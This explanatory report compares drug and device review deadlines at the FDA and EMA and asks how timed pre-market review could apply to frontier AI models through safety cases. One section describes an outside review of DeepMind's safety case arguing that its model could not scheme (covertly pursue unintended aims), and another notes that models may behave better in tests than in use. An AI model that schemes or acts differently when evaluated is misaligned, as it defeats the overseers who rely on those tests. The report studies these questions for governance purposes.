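# Review deadlines and the pace of frontier AI releases

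## What is a review deadline, and why is frontier AI hard to fit to one?

A review deadline is a date by which a public body must decide whether a product may go on sale. For example, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends its test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must examine them and approve the drug before it can be sold. This process is called pre-market review. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does the equivalent scientific work for the European Union, and both agencies work to timetables of several months.

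Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, define a deadline as a target time together with a penalty that the agency bears for missing it, though they point out that some deadlines are merely nominal. Legislatures use deadlines because they can rarely dictate what an agency decides, having given it the subject because it knows more than they do, but they can dictate when it decides, as Gersen and O'Connell (2008) explain in *Deadlines in administrative law*. In Gersen and O'Connell's data on American agencies, deadlines speed up action only modestly, and they argue that agencies shift resources towards work with a deadline and away from other work.

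Legislators do not always choose deadlines well. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis, which required agencies to issue more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023 they had written 224. Writing rules is more open-ended than reviewing one product, but legislators could just as easily set a deadline for AI review without knowing how long the work takes.

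In 2026 the idea of such a review for artificial intelligence reached the White House. The proposals concern frontier models, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. In May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order under which developers would release new models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The order that followed in June set a 30-day window instead. An analysis in Just Security described it as a rejection of "an FDA for AI" that still built the framework a mandatory review would need. By July a critic at the Cato Institute (2026) thought the order might have created such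 an FDA in practice, even though nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. In October Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, called for FDA-style approval (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

### What the reviewer reads

Drug reviewers read a dossier of clinical trials. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers there maintain the document from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

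Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in their sketch for a frontier model, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts, supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the model and with which safeguards. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reader assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

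So even a developer who has run every recommended test must explain why the results make serious harm unlikely. Letting developers choose their own method suits a technology with no settled tests, but it makes reviewing more work, because the reviewer has to judge an argument specific to each case instead of checking compliance with a list of rules. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that some engineers think safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although practitioners mostly rate them effective.

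Usually the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. A nuclear regulator both reviews and decides, while an outside reviewer without a veto can only advise.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that scheming on that scale would take both great skill at stealth and an awareness of the model's own situation, and the model had done poorly on tests of these abilities.

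The reviewers first read the paper separately to avoid groupthink. They then worked out exactly what it claimed, made their own list of ways the model could do damage, weighed the test results and wrote counter-arguments. One of their objections was to the premise about stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone needing to hide anything, because access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary controls were enough. The reviewers found moderate support in the tests for the claim that the model was bad at stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in real use.

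*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that a full assessment of confidence in a safety case would take developers significant effort, with no evident way to shorten it. It also calls for people outside the company to look for flaws.

### Four choices in any timed review

A review deadline limits how long a reviewer has to decide, counted from a defined start. The number of days means little until the designer also decides when the count starts, what pauses it, what happens when time runs out, and who pays for the review.

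The clock can start when the applicant first files, or when the reviewer accepts the file as complete. Starting at the first filing rewards applicants who submit thin files, while starting at acceptance lets an overworked agency delay the deadline by finding fault with the paperwork. Barrett and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether DeepMind's published case covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. A reviewer who could refuse an incomplete file might never have started the clock.

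During a review, reviewers find gaps and ask the applicant about them. A clock-stop is a period that does not count towards the deadline, usually while the applicant prepares its answers. A review with clock-stops has two lengths. Active time excludes these pauses, while elapsed time runs from submission to decision, including them. Barrett and colleagues had almost no chance to ask questions, since DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and commented on a draft near the end. They write that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they discovered very early, and requested the missing analysis before spending more time.

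The default rule determines what happens if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. Under deemed approval, the product can go on sale without a decision. Under the opposite rule, it stays off the market while the agency continues its review. Wu cites *Dolan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court recognised that an official can still have the power to act after a legally enforceable deadline has passed. Voluntary schemes also have a default rule, though it may be unwritten. The developer can release the model when the review window closes, even if the testers have not finished.

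Taxes or user fees from applicants can fund the reviewers. The US Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) linked user fees to the review timetable. Carpenter and colleagues describe a bargain in which drug companies would pay for more FDA staff in return for quicker reviews.

### The two errors

A reviewer can err by approving a product that is unsafe or does not work, or by delaying or refusing one that is safe. In the drug literature, these are type I and type II errors. A longer review makes the right decision more likely, but it also keeps good products from people who need them. *Review time of oncology drugs and its underlying factors*, a study of cancer drugs in China, treats this trade-off as well known.

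Critics of the FDA have long argued that the agency worries too much about approving bad drugs. The opinion piece *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* relies on a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that a 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs with no measurable gain in safety. The piece argues that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would accept roughly a one-in-four chance of approving a drug that does not work, instead of the usual 2.5 per cent. This argument is strong for dying patients, who are themselves harmed by either mistake, but weaker for frontier models, because a model that helps someone mount a cyber-attack harms people who never chose to use it.

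Without a deadline, a reviewer who cared only about the public would keep checking as long as another week's work was expected to prevent more harm than a week's delay would cause. A deadline also penalizes the reviewer personally for delay. Carpenter and colleagues explain that this penalty carries so much weight because anyone can see that an agency has missed a date, and punishment through its budget is certain and quick, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. As the date approaches, the reviewer has a reason to stop checking and decide on the evidence already available.

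That pressure need not favour approval. A reviewer who runs out of time can refuse, and if silence counts as refusal, the more likely mistake is to hold back something safe. Deemed approval makes the opposite mistake more likely, as does any system in which a refusal takes more work to justify than an approval. With drugs, the worry has mostly been about approving too much. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) cite the researcher Olson's suggestion in 2000 that user fees could lead FDA reviewers to accept more risk of approving a bad drug in exchange for delaying fewer good ones. Evidence for or against this is harder to find, since ten of the fifteen studies they surveyed mainly measured how fast the FDA approved drugs.

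### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation for a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They argue that drug approval depends on several conditions. The product is an identifiable molecule. The regulator knows which firm is responsible for it and sees the trial results on roughly the same schedule as the firm. Specialists know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely each problem is. Insurers and licensed prescribers make it difficult to market an unapproved drug unnoticed.

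Frontier AI fits these conditions badly, partly because the product can change. A developer or customer can train a model further on new data (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that lets it plan and use tools (scaffolding), and either step can alter the risk. Nobody has settled how much change makes a new product. This uncertainty also makes evidence harder to combine. Thousands of patients' experiences with a drug can be pooled because they all took the same thing, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also notes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the context, the prompts, the tools and the other systems they interact with.

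Changes after release also limit how long a decision stays valid. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding and for a stated amount of further training. A developer who exceeds that margin must prepare a new case. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate its safety case. They had a particular reason to ask, because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and AI developers are actively working to build many of them.

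Frontier models are also replaced quickly. A successful drug can sell for decades, so a ten-month review takes up a small part of that time. Frontier developers release new models a few months apart, so a ten-month review could outlast a model's whole time at the frontier. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the summary sheet that accompanies the model, dates from June 2025, and the outside review appeared in April 2026. The reviewers were part-time researchers with no deadline. A full-time team with access to the company could probably work faster, but it would have to be much faster to keep up with releases.

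Internal use creates a different timing problem. An abandoned drug on a laboratory shelf poses little danger, but thieves can copy an unreleased model, and the developer's staff may already be using it. DeepMind's safety case concerned this kind of internal deployment. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether that meant certain teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Android and Search. If the review clock starts when the company applies to release a model, these risks are already present. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for a large training run or for operating a large data centre.

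They see the greatest obstacles in testing and enforcement. Drug trials use large samples and concern well-defined harms, while AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Red-teamers attack a model to find its flaws, but they tend to look for problems people have already imagined, much as the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better in tests than in use. A longer deadline would not solve these problems, because a reviewer can spend a year on tests that measure the wrong thing.

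Enforcement requires staff and access. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face no comparable oversight. Small or foreign laboratories might train models without reporting them, although the computing power needed for a frontier model could reveal them. Judging by the FDA's record, promises to finish checks after release are also unreliable. Five years after the agency's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled 31 per cent of their commitments to conduct further studies on those drugs.

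Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with the inspection and removal of products already on sale. It added pre-market review in the 1930s and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. But they also warn that a severe enough AI accident might leave no chance to correct the rules. Regulators may have to build the review process while the models are changing. The practical question is whether outsiders can check a frontier model's safety case well enough, and soon enough, to affect its release, and what should happen when they cannot.

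## How do the drug and device clocks run in the United States?

Deadlines for drug review in the United States grew out of complaints about the "drug lag", the delay between a medicine going on sale abroad and its approval by the FDA. In the late 1950s the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to the Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*. It added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. By the late 1980s the median review took 29 months. BIO (2026), the trade association of the American biotechnology industry, reports that over 70 per cent of new medicines in that period went on sale abroad first, and almost 60 per cent had been on sale abroad for more than a year before the FDA approved them.

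BIO blames the gap on slow reviews. Companies also choose where to apply first, so the share of drugs launched abroad is only a rough measure of the FDA's speed. Still, the agency had more applications than its staff could handle.

Congress addressed the shortage in 1992 with PDUFA, which exchanged fees for quicker reviews. The FDA committed to measurable goals and to public reports on whether it met them. PDUFA comes up for renewal every five years. The American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, says the five-year term is deliberate, giving the agency time to plan its hiring while letting Congress adjust the goals as the science and the workload change.

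The first goal was to act on 90 per cent of applications within 12 months, and in 1997 Congress tightened it to ten months. The current agreement, PDUFA VII, covers applications that arrive between October 2022 and September 2027. HMP Global Learning Network reports that a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would leave the main review goals unchanged.

### The statute and the commitment letter

The review of a new drug has two deadlines. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American law on medicines, gives the FDA 180 days from the filing of an application to approve it or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period. Because this deadline is set by law, a company that has waited past it can ask a federal court to order a decision, though the FDA may still refuse approval.

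The PDUFA goals are in a separate document called the commitment letter. The FDA works out the letter's contents with the industry after hearing from patients and other members of the public. The health department then sends the goals to Congress with its proposal for renewing the fees. The Congressional Record (2022) reprints the department's covering letter for PDUFA VII, which presents the fees as the means of meeting the goals. Congress writes the fees into law but leaves the review dates in the commitment letter, so a company has no legal right to a decision by its goal date.

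Other pressures make the FDA take the goals seriously. It must report its results to Congress every year and, since 2017, publish a list of the goals it missed. Every five years it needs Congress to renew the fees that pay many of its reviewers. Because missing a goal date carries a penalty, the date is a deadline in Carpenter and colleagues' sense, even though no court will enforce it.

The FDA itself describes the goal dates more loosely. In 2025 it let the date pass without a decision on Stealth BioTherapeutics' drug for Barth syndrome, a rare mitochondrial disease. Officials including then-commissioner Marty Makary responded that the dates were targets and that occasional delays for good reason were not unusual, according to Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets*. The FDA approved the drug later that year. In the equivalent letter for medical devices, the FDA and the industry commit to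 the "spirit and intent" of the goals, and the agency keeps its freedom to protect public health.

The standard goal of ten months is longer than the 180 days in the statute. The provision for agreed extensions allows this. Companies have little reason to insist on the shorter period, because an agency forced to decide on day 180 could reject the application.

### A new drug's calendar

Suppose a company submits an application on 2 March 2026 for a new molecular entity, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved. Under the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a standard review would follow this calendar.

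The two sides should meet by 2 January, two months before submission, to agree on what a complete application will contain. They can agree that a few minor items will arrive up to 30 days after submission, in this case by 1 April. Updated data on the drug's shelf life might qualify, but the full report of a major clinical trial would not.

On 1 May, 60 days after submission, the FDA decides whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is not, the agency can refuse to file it. Otherwise, the ten-month review clock starts, so the first two months do not count towards it. By 15 May, day 74, the FDA writes to the company about any problems it has noticed. In the same letter, it gives a planned date for the mid-cycle meeting and says whether it expects to consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts.

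The reviewers hold an internal mid-cycle meeting, which falls around 1 October if it is halfway through the ten months. Within about two weeks of the meeting, they telephone the company to describe any significant problems and safety concerns, ask for further information, and explain whether they are likely to require more studies after approval.

At the late-cycle meeting, the company meets the reviewers and the official who will sign the decision. If there is no advisory committee, the meeting generally takes place at least three months before the goal date, which here means by 1 December. The reviewers send the company a memorandum on the main deficiencies at least ten days before the meeting. If there is an advisory committee, it should meet by 1 January 2027, and the late-cycle meeting must take place at least 12 days before the committee meets. The FDA also aims to tell the company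 by 4 January, eight weeks before the goal date, which studies it will have to carry out after approval.

The goal date is 1 March 2027, about a year after submission. But the FDA plans to complete its specialists' reviews and their supervisors' checks before the late-cycle meeting, which in this example leaves reviewers about seven of the ten months for the main analysis. They can use the rest to work on the problems they have found, while the company can still respond.

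Priority review is for products that would significantly improve the treatment, diagnosis or prevention of a serious condition. The filing decision and the day-74 letter come at the same time as in a standard review, but the clock then runs for six months instead of ten. The same drug would have a late-cycle meeting by 1 September 2026 and a goal date of 1 November, eight months after submission. A pilot scheme aimed to finish reviews in one to two months, but the FDA seems to have shelved it in November 2026, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

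Other applications have their own clocks. For a new version of a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has already approved, the ten or six months start on the day the application arrives. The FDA aims to review changes to how an approved drug is made within four months if they need approval in advance and six months if they do not. In fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), it logged about 3,200 of these manufacturing changes, but only 73 applications for new molecular entities and new biologics, which are medicines made from living sources. Most of the FDA's decisions with a review clock therefore concern products already on sale.

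For each type of application, the FDA must act on 90 per cent of those it receives in a year by their goal dates. An approval counts as acting, and so does a complete response letter, which tells the company that the FDA will not approve the drug in its present form. An extension moves the goal date, so a later decision can still be on time. For example, Hillenbrand (2026) reports in *FDA Extends Povetacicept Review in IgA Nephropathy to February 2027* that the date for a Vertex kidney drug moved from 30 November 2026 to February 2027 after a late addition to the application.

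### Device clocks and FDA days

Medical devices have a separate fee programme and a different way of counting time. Drug goals run in calendar months, and the clock keeps running while the company answers routine questions. Most device goals run in FDA days, which are the calendar days when an accepted submission is under review at the agency, excluding clock-stops. The count begins when the FDA receives the submission or, if the submission was incomplete, the amendment that makes it acceptable.

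The table shows the goal for each of the three main routes to market and the fiscal year 2024 results from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

| Route | What the applicant must show | Goal for a decision | Share that must meet it | On time, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | 90 FDA days | 95% | 99% |
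| De Novo | The device has no equivalent on sale, but regulatory controls short of premarket approval can make it reasonably safe and effective | 150 FDA days | 70% | 99% |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is reasonably safe and effective | 180 FDA days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 90% | 98% without a committee |

Most device submissions go through the 510(k) route, which accounted for 3,131 in fiscal 2024, compared with 72 De Novo requests and 67 submissions in the premarket approval group. Of those 67, 64 did not go to an advisory committee, and nine of the 64 were still within their time limits when the FDA compiled the figures in September 2025. The FDA must also give applicants a substantive response early in the review, within 60 calendar days for 95 per cent of 510(k) submissions and within 90 days for 95 per cent of premarket approval submissions.

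Because FDA days measure only active time, the agreement also sets goals for average elapsed time, which the agency and the industry share responsibility for meeting. For fiscal 2025, the targets were 112 days for a 510(k) submission and 285 for premarket approval. The FDA can meet the goals for its own response times and still miss the elapsed-time goals. For submissions from fiscal 2023 and 2024, it met every response-time goal that it had enough data to judge, but it missed the elapsed-time goal for premarket approval in 2023 and for 510(k) submissions in 2024.

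The draft device agreement for 2028 to 2032 would raise the share of De Novo requests that the FDA must decide within 150 FDA days to 90 per cent, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. MedTech Dive reports that the target for average elapsed time on 510(k) submissions would start at 128 days and fall to 112 by 2032. The starting target would be looser than the one in force for fiscal 2025.

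### How often the FDA meets its dates

Drug reviews are far faster than they were before 1992. The median time to approval for standard applications stayed between about ten and twelve months in nine of the ten fiscal years from 2016 to 2025, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. It reached 15 months in 2023, partly because more of the drugs had new active ingredients and many of those reviews had three-month extensions. The median for priority applications never exceeded eight months. These figures include the time companies spent revising applications that the FDA did not approve on first review.

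The medians are also very close to the goals, so the FDA evidently uses most of the time it has. The priority median was exactly eight months (the two-month filing period plus the six-month clock) in seven of the ten years, and the standard median was 11.9 or 12.0 months in six of the ten.

The deadlines came with money for more reviewers, so the fall from 29 months does not show how much the deadlines contributed. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines speed up American agencies only modestly, which suggests that the extra staff mattered a great deal. The drug lag has also reversed. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre approved 32 of its 46 novel drugs before any other country did, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026).

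Review times had begun to rise again before the staff cuts of 2025. The median for novel products approved in 2024 was 11.7 months, and Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* describes a "swell" of missed goal dates that year. The drug centre's median was 11.8 months. The biologics centre's was 10.6, partly because it had more priority reviews and fewer products that needed a second attempt. Even so, the FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. For new molecular entities and biologics, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones, with four more standard applications not yet due.

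The FDA's record on meetings was worse. Companies meet the FDA for advice while developing a drug, and the commitment letter sets goals for how soon those meetings must take place. In fiscal 2024 the agency scheduled between 79 and 87 per cent of the four longest-established kinds of meeting on time, against a goal of 90 per cent. Investors and patients watch the date of a drug decision, but few outsiders notice a late meeting, so an overworked agency has good reason to put decision deadlines first.

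Thousands of people left the FDA in 2025 through layoffs, retirements and resignations. The FDA's drug centre says it met the goal date for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved that year, or 96 per cent. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* relays a similar finding from the news outlet Endpoints, which looked at 53 novel drugs and biologics. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reports that median review times for 2025 also matched the goals.

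Analysts at the bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11 per cent of its goal dates in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 4 per cent, and linked the delays to pressure within the agency (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*). Rejections rose from an average of 10 per cent to 15 per cent, according to PharmaVoice. A government shutdown that autumn also stopped the agency from accepting new drug applications for a time, which delayed the start of the clock for companies ready to submit.

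These findings can all be true, because they count different things. The drug centre's 96 per cent covers only drugs it approved, so it leaves out applications that were past their goal date and still pending at the end of the year. BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* lists four notable applications held over from the last quarter of 2025, although formal extensions may explain some of them. A median hardly moves when a few reviews run very late. RBC's percentage, by contrast, can shift sharply with a handful of late decisions, because a single quarter contains so few.

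The evidence so far points to a modest rise in late decisions after the cuts, concentrated in the second half of 2025, rather than a general breakdown. Preliminary results for applications received in fiscal 2025 show that the FDA met eight of its ten review goals and fell below 90 per cent on the other two because of a single late application in each. But these results stop at 30 September 2025, when the FDA had acted on only four of that year's 30 standard applications for new molecular entities and biologics. The rest were not yet due, and many would reach their goal dates in 2026, while the agency was still short of staff. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

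## How do regulators meet a deadline when the review takes longer?

Drug regulators usually meet their deadlines, partly because some of the time a review takes doesn't count. In Europe the clock stops while a company answers questions. In the United States the clock for a drug keeps running, but the FDA can postpone the goal date, or turn the application down and start a new clock when the company resubmits it. An agency can therefore meet its deadlines even when the whole review takes twice as long as the deadline allows.

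### The European clock

The EMA has 210 active days to assess an application for a new medicine. Its guide, *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, explains how the agency's committee for human medicines uses them. Two committee members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, lead separate teams that each assess the evidence and write a report. Other members and peer reviewers comment on both reports, and specialists in drug safety examine the company's plan for managing risks. The committee then combines the two reports into one. By day 120 it sends the company a list of questions and stops the clock until the company replies.

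The company usually has three months to reply. The clock restarts at day 121, and the rapporteurs assess the answers. By day 180 the committee normally sends a second list, covering the issues still outstanding. The clock stops again, usually for a month. If major objections remain, the company may have to defend its application before the committee in person. The committee must give its opinion by day 210, and the European Commission then has 67 days to decide whether to authorise the medicine. A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination, which takes up to 60 more active days, but it cannot submit new evidence.

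The EMA guideline *Time allowed for applicants to respond to questions and issues* (2009) sets the limits on pauses. A company with a good scientific reason can have up to three extra months to answer the first list and, in exceptional cases, one extra month for the second. The committee does not normally allow further pauses unless it needs an inspection or more expert advice.

The guideline is meant to give companies enough time to answer properly while discouraging "premature" applications, in which a company waits until the review to supply substantial data that it should have included at the start. Companies therefore should not normally send results from new studies unless the committee has asked for them. Under the guideline, they also should not contact the rapporteurs during the first 120 days, so they may not learn of a serious problem until four months into the review.

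The EMA can give medicines of major public health interest an accelerated assessment of 150 active days. According to *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, a company on this timetable can pause the assessment for one month at most, and if it needs longer, the application returns to the standard timetable. *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* (Basto, Karaya and Zwiers, 2026) covers 60 applications for cancer drugs. The EMA granted accelerated assessment to 14 of them, and eight of those went back to the standard timetable.

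### A review that takes twice as long as its deadline

Suppose the committee gives a company six months to answer the first list of questions, the longest it would normally allow, and the company takes the usual one month to answer the second. If each month is counted as 30 days, the review runs as follows.

| Stage | Length in days | Active days so far | Elapsed days so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 120 | 120 | 120 |
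| First clock-stop | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Assessment of the answers | 60 | 180 | 360 |
| Second clock-stop | 30 | 180 | 390 |
| Final assessment and opinion | 30 | 210 | 420 |

The committee gives its opinion on active day 210 and meets its deadline, but 420 days have passed. If the Commission used all of its 67 days, the company would wait 487 days for a decision.

In 2022 EMA reviews took an average of 401 days, made up of 196 days of assessment and 205 days with the clock stopped, according to the EMA's *Improving efficiency of approval process for new medicines in the EU*. In 2023 assessment rose to 204 days and clock-stops fell to 198, so the total rose by only one day.

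The gap is also wide for gene, cell and tissue therapies. In *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines*, Alaburde, Ivaska and colleagues (2025) found a median of 386 elapsed days and 214 active days between the start of the procedure and the committee's opinion. The active median is above the 210-day limit, so many of these reviews overran it. In the most extreme case, the EMA sent its questions about Spherox, a treatment for damaged cartilage, in April 2013 and did not receive the answers until December 2016.

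### Stricter limits on European pauses

In 2023, 42 per cent of companies seeking authorisation asked for a longer clock-stop because their data were too immature when they applied, according to the EMA. Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* describes companies submitting very early results and expecting to add more during an extended pause.

Applicants for cancer drugs had a better record. In Basto and colleagues' study, companies answered the first list of questions within three months for 45 of the 54 applications on the standard timetable, and took four to six months for the other nine. Company size seemed to matter. The whole procedure took an average of 352 days for large companies and 525 for small ones, although small companies submitted only six of the 60 applications. The study leaves out withdrawn applications, so it probably makes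 applicants look better prepared than they were.

In July 2024 the EMA began to apply the 2009 guideline more strictly. It no longer extends a clock-stop to make up for an immature application or a problem the company could have foreseen. The committee now discusses every extension request, according to the EMA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025).

Pauses have since become shorter, averaging 182 days in 2024, according to the EMA's *Highlight report* (2025), and 159 in 2025, according to the EMA's *Chapter 1*, a review of that year's work. The 2025 average is 46 days below the 2022 peak but still well above the four months that the two pauses usually take together, so many companies must still be getting extensions.

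The average time from the start of the evaluation to the Commission's decision fell by 13 days, from 434 in 2024 to 421 in 2025, according to annual figures in the EMA's *Chapter 2*. The average pause fell by 23 days. The two averages may cover different sets of applications, or other parts of the procedure may have become slower.

Pink Sheet's *EMA's Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* reports that no company that was refused an extension withdrew its application, and that these companies answered within the agreed time. Some of them had evidently asked for more time than they needed. This was an early result, and it does not show whether the quicker answers were as good as those the companies would have given with more time.

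The EMA has also tried to reduce the need for pauses. It wants its assessors to concentrate on key questions and drop the "nice-to-haves", an admission that companies spend time answering some questions that are not essential. In a pilot with 11 applications, companies filled in parts of the assessment report themselves and assessors could ask for clarification early. Neither measure saved assessors time or reduced the number of questions at day 120, according to the EMA's *Highlight report* (2026).

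Better preparation before submission may help more, but progress has been slow. In the second half of 2025, 57 per cent of applications arrived on the announced date, up from 48 per cent in the same period of 2023, according to the EMA's *H2-25 MAAs pipeline monitoring exercise* (2026). Late arrivals disrupt the agency's plans for its assessors, and over 60 per cent of the companies that postponed gave less than 60 days' notice. The agency planned a trial of fuller pre-submission talks, starting in September 2026. Its staff and the industry discussed how to tell whether an application is mature, and the EMA accepted that no single checklist could settle the question, so assessors and companies will have to judge each case together.

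At a meeting with the EMA in June 2025, industry groups proposed that companies receive questions in batches instead of all at once, and that the agency be more flexible when it checks whether an application is complete. The EMA replied that it preferred complete applications from the start, because data that arrive during an assessment cause delays.

### How the FDA moves or restarts its clock

The FDA has no routine clock-stop for drugs. When the problems in an application are too large to resolve before the deadline, the agency has three other ways to meet its review goals.

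The FDA can refuse to file an application, in which case the review clock for a new molecular entity never starts. A company that disagrees can ask for a meeting and then insist that the FDA file the application over protest, but its reviewer will be an agency that has already called the application incomplete. Most companies have more to gain by fixing the application, and the months they spend doing so do not count towards any review goal.

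The FDA can extend the goal date by three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as the report of a new clinical trial or a substantial reanalysis of an old one. The PDUFA VII commitment letter allows one such extension in each round of review, so a standard review can run for 13 months after filing. The FDA can instead keep the original date and decide without considering the new material.

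The third option is to end the round of review with a complete response letter, which lists what is wrong with the application. The company can then resubmit the application, withdraw it or ask for a hearing. Under FDA regulations, a company that receives the letter agrees to extend the statutory review period until it does one of these, so the letter stops the legal clock much as a list of questions does in Europe. If the company does none of them within a year and hasn't asked for more time, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn.

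A resubmission gets a new deadline. The FDA aims to act within two months if the changes are small, such as revised labelling or a safety update, and within six months if they are larger. The application in the previous section was submitted on 2 March 2026 and had a goal date of 1 March 2027. If the FDA sends a complete response letter on that goal date and the company resubmits with a new analysis on 1 September, the next goal date is 1 March 2028. The agency can meet both dates and still approve the drug two years after the company first applied.

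Rejections can lengthen the wait for a drug without adding to the FDA's missed deadlines. They rose in the third quarter of 2025, which is one reason not to judge the agency's performance that year by its punctuality alone.

The FDA does stop the clock for medical devices. If a reviewer of a 510(k) submission finds a gap too large to settle by email or telephone, the FDA asks for additional information and puts the file on hold. If the company doesn't reply within 180 calendar days, the FDA considers the submission withdrawn. When the company replies, the count of FDA days resumes where it stopped. A submission could therefore spend 90 days with the FDA and 180 on hold, and meet its 90-day goal after 270 days. The separate goals for average elapsed time are meant to expose this kind of delay.

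### Comparing the United States, the European Union and Switzerland

How slow Europe's drug regulators look depends on whether one counts clock-stops, the days when the review clock is paused. Kerstin Vokinger, Miquel Serra-Burriel and colleagues compared the FDA, the EMA and the Swiss agency Swissmedic in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2023, using a main sample of 241 drugs approved in all three places from 2011 to 2020. Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop* reports that the EMA was on average only 6 per cent slower than the FDA without clock-stops. With clock-stops included, the EMA was 29 per cent slower and Swissmedic 39 per cent slower. Clock-stops accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in total review time.

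The median review without clock-stops took 39 weeks in the United States and 44 in both the EU and Switzerland. Endpoints News' *US vs. Europe* gives the same figures. For the same drug, the EMA took a median of 3.7 weeks longer than the FDA.

Even in active time, the FDA's lead may partly reflect how often it uses fast-track schemes. About two-thirds of its approvals in the study had used at least one, compared with 21 per cent of the EMA's and 34 per cent of Swissmedic's, and drugs in such schemes had much shorter reviews. The sample also includes only drugs that all three agencies had approved, so it leaves out failed applications, which can be among the slowest.

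The researchers attribute the gap in total time to the design of the two systems. American companies typically meet the FDA before they apply and hear about likely problems then, while European companies often learn of them from the day-120 list. If so, American companies do before submission some of the work that European companies do during a clock-stop, and a comparison that starts at submission makes the American process look shorter than it is. The European Commission proposed in 2023 to give companies more scientific support before they apply and to cut the EMA's limit from 210 active days to 180. The lower limit would save at most 30 days of a procedure that still averaged 421 days in 2025, and companies could cancel this out by taking longer to answer.

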